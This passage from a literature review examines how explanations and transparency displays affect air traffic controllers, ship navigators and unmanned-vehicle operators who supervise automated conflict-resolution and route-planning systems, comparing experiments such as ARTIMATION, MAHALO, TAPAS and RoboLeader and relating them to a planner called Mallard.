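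People do not always use what they ask for in an interview. None of the eight controllers had the proposed system in front of them, and it is easy to want a "Why?" button when not handling traffic. The interviews also cannot show whether the explanations controllers asked for would improve their decisions.

How much the system should show depends on what it may do by itself. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant with three modes. It can monitor and inform, recommend an action and wait for confirmation, or start a task and notify the controller, who can veto it. The display shows who owns each task and gives short reasons for proposed actions. The team held structured workshops with expert controllers to establish how far ahead the assistant should show its intentions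 and how selective its explanations should be. The assistant is limited to non-critical support tasks, so a rationale long enough for those tasks may be too short for a clearance that keeps two aircraft apart.

### Learning where a tool goes wrong

Controllers already rely on tools that make mistakes, mostly tools that predict conflicts. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, studied how controllers cope with those mistakes. They observed work in two UK operations rooms and in simulator training, and held discussions averaging about an hour with 12 controllers and with instructors. This kind of fieldwork, called ethnography, can pick up habits that people would not think to mention in an interview, but it cannot measure how often those habits lead to the right decision.

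One controller recalled a tool that listed many potential conflicts for any aircraft they wanted to climb. At least half were never conflicts, and controllers had to "get good at weeding out" the spurious ones. Another said 90% of what a tool did was "spot on", but they were careful in situations where it had caught them out before. In an article that the news site Stuff republished in August 2026, a controller remembers being nervous when an automatic conflict alert first arrived but soon gaining confidence in it, and puts its accuracy at 98%, "or whatever they are".

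These percentages are impressions, and the controllers may have been talking about different tools. But each describes learning which situations a tool handles badly. Procter and Rouncefield call the resulting mental map of a tool's stronger and weaker areas its "trust contours". They argue that an imperfect AI tool can still be useful as long as controllers can recognise where it is weak.

Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, list what controllers draw on to do this. They learn from their own experience and from colleagues which cases need a second look. They use what they know about how the tool works and compare its output with that of other tools. They are also trained never to rely on tools alone when making a decision.

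Named conflict classes could make the first of these easier. Controllers work in watches, groups of about 15 who regularly share a shift, and they swap tips about their tools. A tip has to include when it applies. "It overreacts to slow catch-ups" is easy to remember, and easy to act on if the display labels catch-ups. A tip that an agent sometimes picks an odd path is much less useful. But the classes only help with faults that are specific to certain kinds of conflict, and a poor wind forecast could spoil a plan for any kind.

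Sharing matters most for rare faults. Suppose one proposal in 500 has a particular fault, and each controller sees 40 proposals a shift. A single controller would see the fault about once every 12 or 13 shifts and might never notice a pattern. Fifteen controllers would together see 600 proposals a shift and would expect to find the fault about once. But the 2025 study also found that different watches use the same tools differently, so one watch may learn about a fault that another rarely encounters.

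According to the 2026 study, controllers take more shortcuts and leave more unsaid with an experienced colleague whose style they know, and are more cautious and explicit about their intentions with someone new. They might similarly want full reasons from an unfamiliar agent and fewer as they get to know it. A software update could then make the agent unfamiliar again, and the display would need to restore the fuller explanations. With a new colleague, controllers can at least trust the training and validation that qualified that person.

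A controller also needs practice to judge a rationale. The controllers who dismissed TomJet knew from their work how little a 12-knot difference matters. UK controllers must handle traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their validation, and Procter and Rouncefield warn that controllers' skills could decline if they only supervise an agent. They suggest rotating roles and giving controllers regular hands-on practice. Without that practice, a controller could lose the ability to spot a wrong step in a plan, even after reading every step.

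## Controlled experiments with air traffic controllers

An experiment is needed to test whether the information controllers ask for in interviews changes how they respond to a proposal. Two European projects, ARTIMATION and MAHALO, showed controllers conflict resolutions with different amounts of explanation and compared the results. Neither found that more explanation consistently helped.

### One solution shown in three ways

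ARTIMATION's conflict resolver was a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps a pool of candidate solutions and repeatedly alters and recombines the better ones. The algorithm scored each candidate, a set of flight paths, on how long any conflicts lasted, how long the paths were and how many instructions the controller would have to give. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of three displays of the winning candidate.

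The solution-only display (the "black box") showed the proposed paths, where and in what order to give instructions, and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heat map added green areas where the algorithm had found safe paths and red areas where the paths it tried led to a conflict. The storyboard showed the traffic at each step of the solution. It could also include a less efficient alternative and a "limit solution", which showed what the controller would have to do after a delay.

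The participants were 11 experts and 10 students about to join a control centre. The paper's abstract reverses these numbers, but its method section and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) both give 11 experts. Seven of the experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers who worked in research or training. In each trial, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they would use, and answered questions. Everyone saw three scenarios with each display, the first as a warm-up.

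Later papers often cite ARTIMATION for the finding that controllers preferred the solution-only display. For example, *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* (Zou and Borst, 2026) attributes the preference to time pressure. It relies on preliminary results from *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022), where eight of nine experts preferred that display.

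The full results support the claim for experts, all 11 of whom chose the solution-only display. Of the ten students, six chose the solution-only display, three the heat map and one the storyboard. If students picked at random, six or more of the ten would choose the solution-only display about 8% of the time. The 2024 paper also describes students as generally favouring the heat map, which contradicts its count.

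The questionnaire results were consistent with the experts' choices. Participants as a whole found the solution-only display more acceptable than the heat map (*p* = 0.033) or the storyboard (*p* < 0.001), and reported understanding its solutions better than the storyboard's (*p* = 0.030). Experts rated their understanding of how a solution was generated at an average of 4.0 out of 5 for the solution-only display, 3.5 for the heat map and 3.2 for the storyboard. These differences were not significant, but the displays designed to explain the solution did not make experts feel that they understood it better.

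Part of the problem was how the heat map was drawn. Experts said that its coloured areas cluttered the radar picture and made it hard to tell which aircraft were in conflict. They also objected to the red, which on their screens means that immediate action is needed. A better design could fix these faults but not the time a heat map takes to read, and one expert said controllers have "one second to understand the proposal by a tool".

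The experts also wanted to know which criteria lay behind the algorithm's proposals, but the displays didn't show this. Experienced controllers sometimes move several aircraft a little to spread the disruption, while the algorithm tended to move fewer aircraft. A heat map shows which paths are safe, but not why the algorithm would delay one flight by a lot rather than three by a little. Mallard's log similarly omits the experts' reasons for their ranking.

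These results concern preferences and self-reported understanding. The participants drew a solution after every display, so the researchers could have compared how safe and efficient the drawings were, but they report no such comparison. This matters because a display that experts dislike might still lead them to better solutions.

### A later analysis with the opposite result

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) compares just the solution-only display and the heat map. Its 21 participants match the earlier ones in number, age and occupation, so they are almost certainly the same people. In this analysis, participants were more willing to use the tool with the heat map (*p* = 0.048), and recordings of their brain activity indicated a lower mental workload (*p* = 0.034).

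The result on willingness contradicts the 2024 paper. Both papers combined answers to the same two statements, one about wanting to use the tool in future and one about liking its interface. The solution-only display scored significantly higher than the heat map in 2024, but the heat map scored higher in 2025. Cartocci and colleagues do not explain the reversal. For experts, the 2024 result is easier to believe because it agrees with what all 11 of them said afterwards. The project's data are public, so another researcher could check which display scored higher.

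The workload result is new, but it is small and ambiguous. Cartocci and colleagues divided the strength of one kind of brain wave at the front of the head by the strength of another kind further back, a ratio that usually rises with mental effort. A lower ratio could mean that the heat map saved participants effort, or that they made less effort to read it. Measures of speed and accuracy could help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers acknowledge that they have none.

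The preliminary report from 2022 also supported explanation, concluding that the fuller displays increased experts' trust and situation awareness (their grasp of what was present and what would happen next) without making their decisions less efficient. On a five-point scale, the experts' average trust rating was 2.89 for the solution-only display and 3.22 for the heat map, a difference of three points in total across nine experts. In the full sample, trust did not differ significantly between displays.

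### Replaying controllers' own solutions

If controllers reject advice because it isn't what they would have done, matching the advice more closely to their own solutions (greater strategic conformance) may help more than explaining it. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) tested this idea with 16 experienced controllers in a simulation that allowed only horizontal manoeuvres.

Each controller first solved the same conflict four times without knowing it was a repeat. Westin identified the controller's usual solution and, in a later simulation, presented it as advice from an automated system. In other trials, the advice was a colleague's safe but contrasting solution to the same conflict. Because no algorithm generated the advice, he could vary how closely it matched the controller's own solution without comparing a good algorithm with a bad one.

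Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than a colleague's, agreed with them more strongly and responded to them faster. But they still disagreed with their own solutions in 25% of cases. A system whose proposals controllers agree with 75% of the time may therefore be doing as well as one that proposes the controllers' own solutions.

Westin ran three more studies to look for the cause of these disagreements. In one, he told five controllers that the advice came from either a person or a machine. In questionnaires they slightly preferred the human adviser, but the source made no difference to their behaviour in the simulation. Five people are too few to rule out a modest bias.

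Another study compared two versions of a solution space diagram, which shows which headings and speeds would bring an aircraft into conflict. Nine trainees understood the fuller version better, but it did not change the effect of conformance. They also used speed changes more often to solve conflicts with it. Westin had recorded the trainees' own solutions while they used the simpler version, so the advice may no longer have matched what they would do. A display can change which solution an operator prefers as well as how well they understand someone else's. Mallard's labels could do the same if seeing "lateral separation" at the top of a plan makes a controller less likely to think of a descent.

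The last study examined how consistently controllers had solved the repeated conflicts. Each controller was consistent in broad choices, such as whether to turn an aircraft in front of or behind another and whether to move one aircraft or both, but inconsistent in details, such as whether to turn left or right and the exact heading. Different controllers often disagreed even on the broad choices.

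These findings support Mallard's separation of strategies from parameters, since controllers' strategies seem to be more stable than the parameters they choose. Westin also warns against trying too hard to match people, because operators may accept and trust a system that copies their style regardless of how well it performs.

### Changing the advice and the display together

The MAHALO project varied conformance and transparency in the same experiment. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) reports that 34 controllers took part. Two were excluded because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Later summaries by the project's members give totals of 35 and 36.

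The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand: six scenarios, each repeated six times. The researchers planned to train a separate machine-learning model on each controller's solutions, but there was too little data for the models to work reliably, so they based the personal advice on consistent patterns in each controller's solutions to the same conflict. A second kind of advice came from a model trained on the whole group's solutions. A third came from an optimising program that used no data from the controllers and tried to avoid losses of separation with as little detour as possible.

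Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that proposed a new heading for one of two aircraft in conflict. They saw each kind of advice with three displays:

- a line showing the proposed heading
- the line and a solution space diagram
- the line, the diagram and a text explanation.

The experimental paper describes the text only as an explanation of the chosen solution, including the target distance between the aircraft. The "why" that Fennedy and colleagues report in this condition may therefore have been little more than the value of that distance.

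With three kinds of advice, three displays and two conflicts, each controller completed 18 runs. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, later summarised the results as significant effects of conformance and no main effect of transparency. A main effect is an average effect of one factor across all levels of the other. The original statistics support this summary, but the effects of conformance did not all point in the same direction:

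| Country and angle between the tracks | Separation the optimised advice aimed for | Advice controllers agreed with most | Effect of conformance on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | 6.6 miles | Optimised | *p* = 0.003 |
| Italy, 134° | 7.7 miles | No clear difference | Not significant |
| Sweden, 68° | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised | *p* < 0.001 |
| Sweden, 134° | 10.5 miles | Personal and group | *p* < 0.001 |

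In the first Italian scenario, controllers preferred the optimised advice, which ignored their individual preferences, to the personal advice. They changed the separation in the optimised advice by an average of 0.54 miles before accepting it, compared with 1.62 miles for the personal advice. They also rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution, a difference that was significant with the simplest display. The personal advice had therefore failed to match how the controllers solved the scenario. Westin and colleagues point out that they had only six solutions to base each controller's personal advice on, and that most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much.

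Personal advice did better in Sweden, where controllers agreed with it more than with the group's advice in one scenario and more than with the optimised advice in the other. In the 68° scenario, they also responded to it faster than to the group's advice. The experiment shows that the choice of advice matters, but it is weak evidence that personal advice is better.

The researchers expected controllers to respond better with the fuller displays. They found no significant main effect of transparency, and the trend was in the opposite direction. In the second Italian scenario, the display interacted with the type of advice (*p* = 0.011). As controllers saw more information, they agreed more with the group's advice and less with the personal and optimised advice.

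This does not prove that explanations make no difference, partly because the samples were small. With 14 people, a simple comparison of two displays has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average change is at least about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, so a moderate benefit could easily go undetected.

Westin and colleagues compared all nine combinations of advice and display at once when they analysed acceptance and ratings of understanding, so their statistics cannot separate the effects of the display from those of the advice. Understanding is the most relevant measure here, and its ratings also had little room to improve. In Sweden, the middle half of the ratings for personal advice lay between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale even when controllers saw only the heading line.

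The task may have been too easy to need explaining. Each conflict involved two aircraft at the same level, and most ARTIMATION participants had said that automated solutions were not useful for conflicts between two aircraft. Controllers had also solved each MAHALO conflict six times by hand before meeting it nine more times in the main experiment, so they had little to learn from an explanation of it.

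### The separation a controller prefers

Transparency could also have had opposite effects on different controllers. Suppose the display shows that a proposal aims for 10.5 miles of separation. A controller who likes to keep aircraft 10 miles apart may accept it, while one who considers 7 miles enough may reduce the turn. The display has helped both controllers judge the proposal, but average acceptance may not change.

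To look for such a pattern, Westin and colleagues split the controllers at each site by how close their usual separation was to the one the optimised advice aimed for. In the second Italian scenario with the fullest display, the median controller in the closer group kept the proposed separation, while the median controller in the other group changed it by 2.57 miles. In the second Swedish scenario, the median changes were 1.05 and 3.24 miles. Differences with the simpler displays generally went the same way but were not significant.

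This pattern is plausible but tentative. Seven measures, three displays, two scenarios and two countries allow 84 comparisons between the groups, and the paper lists 11 that were significant at the 5% level. If the researchers made all 84 and there were no real differences, about four would be significant by chance. Eleven is more than that, but the reported results don't establish which of the differences are real.

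Westin and colleagues conclude that a transparent display should help operators decide whether a solution suits the situation, not persuade them to accept it. Cocchioni and colleagues go further and conclude in their summary that controllers do not need transparency from a system that does the right thing. That conclusion doesn't help a controller who has to decide whether the system is doing the right thing. The MAHALO researchers do not describe including deliberately faulty advice, without which they could not test how well their displays supported that decision. Cocchioni and colleagues also recommend explanations when the operator and the system disagree, which implies that transparency is sometimes needed.

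### When controllers used the explanations

TAPAS provides evidence about timing from a more realistic setting, but it did not compare displays, so it cannot measure the effect of an explanation. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues describe three days of simulations with Spanish controllers in two upper-airspace sectors near Madrid. A program trained by reinforcement learning checked for conflicts over the next ten minutes and proposed clearances. In some runs it also carried them out.

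The researchers gave controllers a table of facts about each conflict and a ranked list of clearances, but no account of how the program had chosen them. Controllers said this was enough. They mainly wanted the callsigns, the time to the conflict, the predicted smallest distance between aircraft, the best solution, and the point where the aircraft should resume its flight plan. They preferred to see one solution by default, with the option to look for more.

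Mallard's plans contain the last item on the controllers' list, because each manoeuvre includes the condition for rejoining the route. Valle and colleagues report that an incomplete resolution, such as one that does not return the aircraft to its flight plan, may reduce trust. This supports showing a complete manoeuvre instead of a single heading, even if the controller never reads the reason for the manoeuvre.

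Controllers valued explanations during training, but rarely looked at them again once they understood the program's approach. They often accepted a clearance they would not have chosen themselves, provided it solved the conflict. In some runs at the highest level of automation, the researchers made the system malfunction, and the controllers noticed and took over every time. These controllers were well trained and had recently been controlling traffic by hand. They worried that years of only monitoring would erode the skills they needed to step in.

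TAPAS also tested a planning tool that balances traffic against sector capacity a day in advance. Its users had more time, and the tool could explain each flight's delay with a decision tree. They still found the step-by-step account of how the tool reached its solution too detailed for daily work, though probably useful for training and certification. They preferred totals for each sector, from which they could trace a measure down to the flights it affected. An operator might use a hierarchical plan in a similar way, starting at the top and opening a lower level only when something looks wrong.

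The planners already relied on EUROCONTROL's CASA algorithm, which assigns delays to flights automatically and gives no explanations. They trusted it because it resolved the imbalances. But a planner who distrusts a delay has hours to query it, while a controller may have three minutes to query a clearance.

Zou and Borst's 2026 questionnaire study at Delft asked twelve air traffic controllers and twelve drone experts when they would want different kinds of information about automated drone traffic near an airport. Participants rated 20 items for three imagined situations: a single drone whose path conflicts with a landing aircraft, the same conflict when the automation fails to find a path, and several drones at once.

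The researchers distinguish operational transparency, which covers the proposed path, its purpose and its expected results, from engineering transparency, which covers the paths the program explored, their costs and the search process. Both include limits such as battery range and protected airspace. Controllers and drone experts each rated operational information as more useful (*p* < 0.01 for both). One controller wanted to know why the system had chosen a route and what the route's disadvantages were, but not how the system had found it.

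Engineering information seemed more useful when the automation failed, because people wanted to know what had gone wrong, and least useful with several drones. More than a quarter of the controllers never wanted to see the program's inner workings. Zou and Borst also found that both groups, without having heard of the researchers' categories, sorted the items into expected results, solutions and their limits, and the program's internal process.

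This suggests that Mallard should hide the list of rejected strategies when its search succeeds and offer it when the search fails. After a failed search, Mallard also falls back on its emergency manoeuvre and alerts the controller. The alert would be more useful if it included a reason, such as "Descent blocked by traffic at 32,000 feet", as well as the fallback levels. The survey cannot show whether a controller would have time to read the reason, because the participants only imagined the failure.

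### How close the displays came to a hierarchical plan

None of these studies describes a display that named a conflict class, a strategy and a manoeuvre as separate levels. They did test parts of what such a plan contains:

| Display | Closest counterpart in a hierarchical plan |
|---|---|
| ARTIMATION, solution only | The planned paths and the order of the clearances |
| ARTIMATION, heat map | Tested alternatives, merged into safe and unsafe areas |
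| ARTIMATION, storyboard | The steps of a manoeuvre, sometimes with an alternative |
| MAHALO, heading line | A single action |
| MAHALO, diagram and text | An action, the other available headings and the target separation |
| TAPAS, tables | A description of the conflict and a ranked list of clearances |

The missing labels could make a difference, because a label such as "Head-on, level" takes less time to read than a heat map, covers none of the radar picture, and could reveal a misclassification that the paths alone would hide. The poor results for heat maps and storyboards therefore do not show that a short class and strategy label would fail, though they give no reason to expect it to succeed either. TAPAS controllers found a drawing of the conflict redundant because they could already see the conflict on the radar, and a class label may be redundant for the same reason.

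The experiments are evidence against assuming that a fuller rationale is better. ARTIMATION's solution-only display resembles the live display that Kent and colleagues propose, which always shows paths and clearance points and gives the reasoning on request. The experts unanimously chose the solution-only display, which supports that default for routine conflicts but leaves open what to show when the system and the controller disagree.

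Researchers can study such disagreements more precisely with MAHALO. Controllers could "nudge" the proposed heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its level. In Sweden, they could also reject the advice and move the other aircraft. In Mallard's terms, a nudge accepts the strategy and changes a parameter, while replacing a turn with a level change rejects the strategy. Counting both as partial acceptance would hide this distinction.

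The distinction also affects which explanation is worth showing. A controller who adjusts a heading slightly to gain two miles of separation already accepts the strategy, so a better explanation of why the system chose a turn would not help. In Mallard, the two lanes are always 7 miles apart, so a controller who prefers 9 miles for a head-on pair cannot adjust the lane change and would have to choose another strategy. The log would then record a rejected strategy, although the controller objected only to the distance.

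## Controlled experiments with ship navigators and unmanned-vehicle operators

Researchers have come closer to testing a layered rationale at sea than in the air. In most waters no controller keeps ships apart, so crews avoid each other by following the Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs, which sorts encounters into classes and gives each ship a role. When a system labels an encounter "head-on", every navigator knows the term from training.

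### Three encounters and two roles

For two motor ships in sight of each other, the main rules are:

| Encounter | Who gives way |
|---|---|
| Head-on | Both ships, each turning to starboard (right) |
| Crossing | The ship that has the other on its starboard side |
| Overtaking | The ship that is overtaking |

A ship that does not have to give way must "stand on", which means holding its course and speed so that the other crew can predict where it will be. There are exceptions, such as for a ship that cannot manoeuvre freely because it is refuelling.

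Unlike Mallard's conflict classes, these labels justify the action as well as describe the geometry. "Crossing, give way" does both because a navigator who sees the other ship to starboard knows that their own ship has to move. Mallard's class for BAW123 and AEU666 (crossing, one level, one climbing, similar speeds) describes the geometry in more detail, but it has no rule for which aircraft the controller should move.

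### A display that starts with the decision

Koen van de Merwe and colleagues, at the University of South-Eastern Norway and the ship-certification company DNV, studied what a person needs to see when supervising a ship that avoids collisions by itself. The doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* brings the work together. The researchers began with a task analysis, observing and interviewing 11 navigators to find out what information they need to apply the COLREGs and would need to supervise a system that applied them.

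The analysis produced a list of information but did not determine how much of it to show, or when. van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, expected that showing everything at once would overload the supervisor, while showing a single item would hide the system's reasoning. They divided the list using a standard model of information processing, in which a person or machine acquires information, analyses it, selects a decision and carries it out. This gave three layers for the radar screen:

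| Layer | What it adds | Closest counterpart in Mallard |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The planned track for the next 18 minutes, the ship's role ("GW" for give way), and its current and next actions | The manoeuvre and its clearances |
| Analysis | The ship on a collision course in red, another relevant ship in orange, the type of conflict ("HO" for head-on), and where there is room to manoeuvre | The conflict class and the aircraft involved |
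| Input | Every ship detected, with a provisional classification, and the state of the sensors | The positions and flight plans Mallard reads |

In one example, the supervised ship meets another ship head-on. The decision layer shows that the supervised ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard to give way.

A collision-avoidance system works from sensor data to a decision, but van de Merwe and colleagues show these steps to the supervisor in reverse. They argue that a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision. If the planned track passes well clear, the supervisor may need nothing else. If the track looks odd, the analysis may show that the system is avoiding a second ship. If the analysis also looks odd, the input layer may show a failed sensor. The researchers proposed this order as a plausible starting point and had not yet tested it against others.

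Showing the type of conflict only in the analysis layer has a drawback. Suppose a fast ship is overtaking a slower one ahead and to its left. The fast ship must give way, but a system that mistakes the encounter for a crossing will label it the stand-on ship. The decision layer would then show a straight track and a stand-on label, and neither would look wrong. An operator who compared the "crossing" label in the analysis layer with the radar could see the mistake.

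### Seventy traffic situations

To test the layers, the researchers created 70 encounters in a desktop simulator, enough that participants would not start recognising them. In 26, the ship faced an ordinary head-on, crossing or overtaking conflict, and in 12 there was no risk of collision. The ship had to stand on in 8, met another ship with restricted manoeuvrability in 12, and sailed near land in the remaining 12. The researchers classed half of the encounters as high complexity because obstacles such as a buoy limited how the ship could turn.

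One navigator built the situations, and two others reviewed them in a day-and-a-half workshop. The reviewers said whether there was a risk of collision, what type of encounter it was and whether the ship should give way. They also rated how realistic each situation was. Their answers showed whether other navigators would classify the encounters as the designer had. Kent and colleagues could run the same check on Mallard by having controllers sort conflicts into its 36 classes without help. If the controllers disagreed about where "crossing" becomes "parallel", those labels would need revision.

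In a second workshop, two navigators with 5 and 19 years' experience talked through five situations with the layers displayed. The researchers asked them how the system would resolve each conflict, not how they would resolve it themselves. This is a better question than whether the display seems clear, because the answer can be checked against what the system would do. Two people are enough to find confusing symbols but too few to estimate how often navigators would misread them.

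### What 34 navigators understood

In the main experiment, from the 2024 paper *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity* by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 34 navigators interpreted information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. The situations had two levels of complexity, and the display had four versions that showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. If the researchers divided the situations evenly, each combination of display version and complexity level had two.

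| Measure | With a more transparent display | With more complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Better | Worse |
| Mental workload | No increase | Worse |
| Time to understand the decision and planned actions | Longer when the display showed the reasoning | Longer |

Researchers commonly divide situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Complex traffic generally reduced awareness whatever the display showed, except that the more transparent displays cancelled this effect on comprehension.

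The paper's abstract links the slower understanding to the display of reasoning, but the gain in awareness to transparency in general rather than to any one layer, so it does not establish that naming the type of conflict helped. The "effects on SA and task performance" listed in the thesis are not both benefits, since the performance effect in the abstract is the longer time.

The gain in comprehension should also be interpreted cautiously, because comprehension here meant understanding the agent's reasoning, and a display that shows the reasoning gives navigators much of the answer. The result is still useful because it shows that navigators could find and absorb the information in complex traffic, whereas ARTIMATION's experts complained that its heat map cluttered their screens. But a navigator who understands why a system is turning to starboard may still not notice that the turn is a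 mistake.

Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to take care before applying their findings to time-critical work. A later simulator study that van de Merwe also worked on, *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025), tested layers of labels, diagrams and simulations with nautical students and licensed navigators. Participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next. The layers did not improve awareness at every level, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making, which is another reason for caution. If better-informed supervisors leave more to the system, their awareness scores could rise while they become less likely to step in.

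### More than one ship to avoid

An earlier study, *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023), shows what a navigator misses when the display gives only the proposed track. Seven deck-officer students were asked to imagine supervising eight ships from shore. When a ship raised an alert, the student went to a simulated bridge and had at least 60 seconds to accept the proposed route or choose another. An experienced navigator had planned the eight routes in advance. Four were deliberately poor, though they would not have caused a collision.

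The students said they could usually explain a route from the traffic and the COLREGs, but five of the seven found this much harder when the system was avoiding more than one ship. In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard, and students thought the proposed route turned to port and passed ahead of both. It actually passed behind the first ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the second. A short text such as "Pass behind the first ship, then turn away from the second" would have removed the ambiguity, so a strategy label can still be useful when the path is drawn.

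All seven wanted to fast-forward the situation and see the outcome. Four wanted to know which rule the system was applying, three wanted it to mark the ships it had considered, and two asked for a ranked list of alternatives. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of understanding the system's reasoning at 87 on average, and how easily they had understood it at 59.

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built a display that compares the proposed route with alternatives. Their planner gives each possible route *τ* in a situation *S* a total cost, the sum of seven separate costs for such things as collision risk, breaking the COLREGs and leaving the planned course. It picks the route with the lowest total, *τ\**. To explain why it rejected another route *τ′*, the program first finds every cost *f* on which the chosen route does better:

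*F*<sub>exp</sub> = { *f* : *f*(*S*, *τ\**) < *f*(*S*, *τ′*) }

It then shows the one with the largest difference in terms a navigator would recognise. For collision risk, it shows the distance at which the ships will pass.

This keeps the explanation short, but it leaves out the price of the chosen route. Suppose the planner compares a turn with a reduction in speed:

| Cost | Turn | Slow down |
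|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 6 |
| Breaking the COLREGs | 0 | 1 |
| Leaving the planned course and speed | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 8 |

The display would show that the turn leaves more distance between the ships, but not that it scores worse on deviation or that the total scores were almost equal. A supervisor with a good reason to stay on course might choose differently after seeing both of those facts.

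Four experienced ship's officers used this display to watch four simulated encounters and accepted or declined each proposal. They could pause and rewind. They rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system, but were less sure that they had enough information to decide, and their answers suggested a higher workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanation of a simple encounter because the track was self-explanatory. Another thought the explanations could speed up reactions when several ships were involved.

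All four navigators accepted the proposals in the first two trials. When two ships approached head-on, three declined because they wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that would break one of the COLREGs. The system had the same rules as the navigators but no option to radio other ships, and a better explanation of its route would not have added one. Every trial included explanations, so Jose and colleagues could not measure whether the explanations changed anyone's decision.

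### Seventeen earlier experiments

Before designing their own experiment, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched for controlled studies of transparency in safety-critical work. Of 1,714 search results, 17 met their criteria. Nine were military and none involved ships. The results depended on what participants had to do:

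| Participants' task | Studies | Effects of greater transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Judge proposals | 6 | More correct decisions in three studies and no change in one; workload unchanged; response times mixed |
| Supervise automation and step in | 5 | Mostly better performance, with better or unchanged awareness and often lower workload |
| Only monitor | 6 | Unclear, and performance hardly measured |

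The first row is closest to a controller deciding whether to accept one of Mallard's plans. In one study in that row, participants played air traffic controllers who accepted or rejected conflict advisories, and greater transparency reduced separation conflicts. In another, airline pilots checked proposed diversions less when the planner was more transparent. Less checking saves time if the diversion is sound but is a mistake if it isn't.

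The overall trend is encouraging, but 12 of the 17 studies used participants who were not experts in the task, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. All the studies added information cumulatively, so if participants do best with layers one, two and three together, the third layer may have helped by itself or only in combination with the others. A test of Mallard's class label would need a condition that shows the label without the rest of the rationale.

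The most relevant warning comes from nuclear power. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed control-room operators. In two of them, displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components, and operators noticed more faults and responded to them faster. In the third, an agent started up the whole plant by itself, and separate displays showed its actions. Operators' awareness and workload did not change, but they became worse at noticing deviations in the plant.

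Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not watch both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. Mallard resembles the agent in the third experiment because it plans for a whole sector. Kent and colleagues intend to keep Mallard's reasoning in a separate view that controllers open on request, so a controller who opens it may miss something on the radar.

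### When an agent is wrong a third of the time

An explanation should help an operator reject bad proposals as well as accept good ones. Wright, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory that used RoboLeader, a program that recommends routes. Each participant supervised a convoy of one crewed vehicle, one unmanned ground vehicle and one drone. Icons on a map marked possible hazards ahead, and a commander sent messages confirming whether they were real. RoboLeader recommended a detour each time, and the participant could accept it or stay on the original route. The recommendation was right 66% of the time.

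Participants also watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions about the situation, so they had a reason to accept recommendations without checking them. The researchers call this behaviour complacency, and they measured it mainly by counting how often people accepted a wrong recommendation. They compared three kinds of message:

- a notice that RoboLeader recommended a detour
- the notice and the reason for it
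- the notice, the reason and the time at which RoboLeader had received the information.

In the first experiment, 60 people, mostly young adults, saw information about their current route but not about the detour. Giving them the reason for the detour reduced complacency. Wright (2016) adds in her dissertation, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, that this did not increase workload or response time.

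Adding the time of the information reversed the benefit. Participants became more complacent, made worse decisions and were worse at judging when to trust the agent. The time was relevant because an old report of fog is weaker evidence than a new one, but participants had to decide for themselves how old was too old. Wright and colleagues attribute the harm to this ambiguity.

A second experiment also showed participants the hazards on the proposed detour. Giving the reason now had little effect on complacency, presumably because people could compare the routes themselves. Showing the time of the information again led to worse decisions, made faster. Comparing the experiments, Wright found that people with more information about the routes rejected more recommendations, whatever message they received, and reported less trust in the agent.

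Controllers are closer to the second group, since their radar shows the traffic around both the current path and most alternatives. A reason may therefore add little when it repeats what is on the radar, and more when it draws on something the controller cannot see, such as the simulated effect of a different wind. The result for the time of the information suggests how to word such a reason. "Safe if the wind is up to 30 knots stronger" would state what the uncertainty means for the decision, while "Wind forecast 40 minutes old" would leave the controller to judge whether the plan is still safe.

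### Choosing between plans for unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) and *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) report two other experiments in the same line of military research. Both asked participants to defend a base with a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. An agent proposed plans based on the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and participants had to choose the best. The displays added the agent's reasoning to the basic plan, and then its predictions and their uncertainty.

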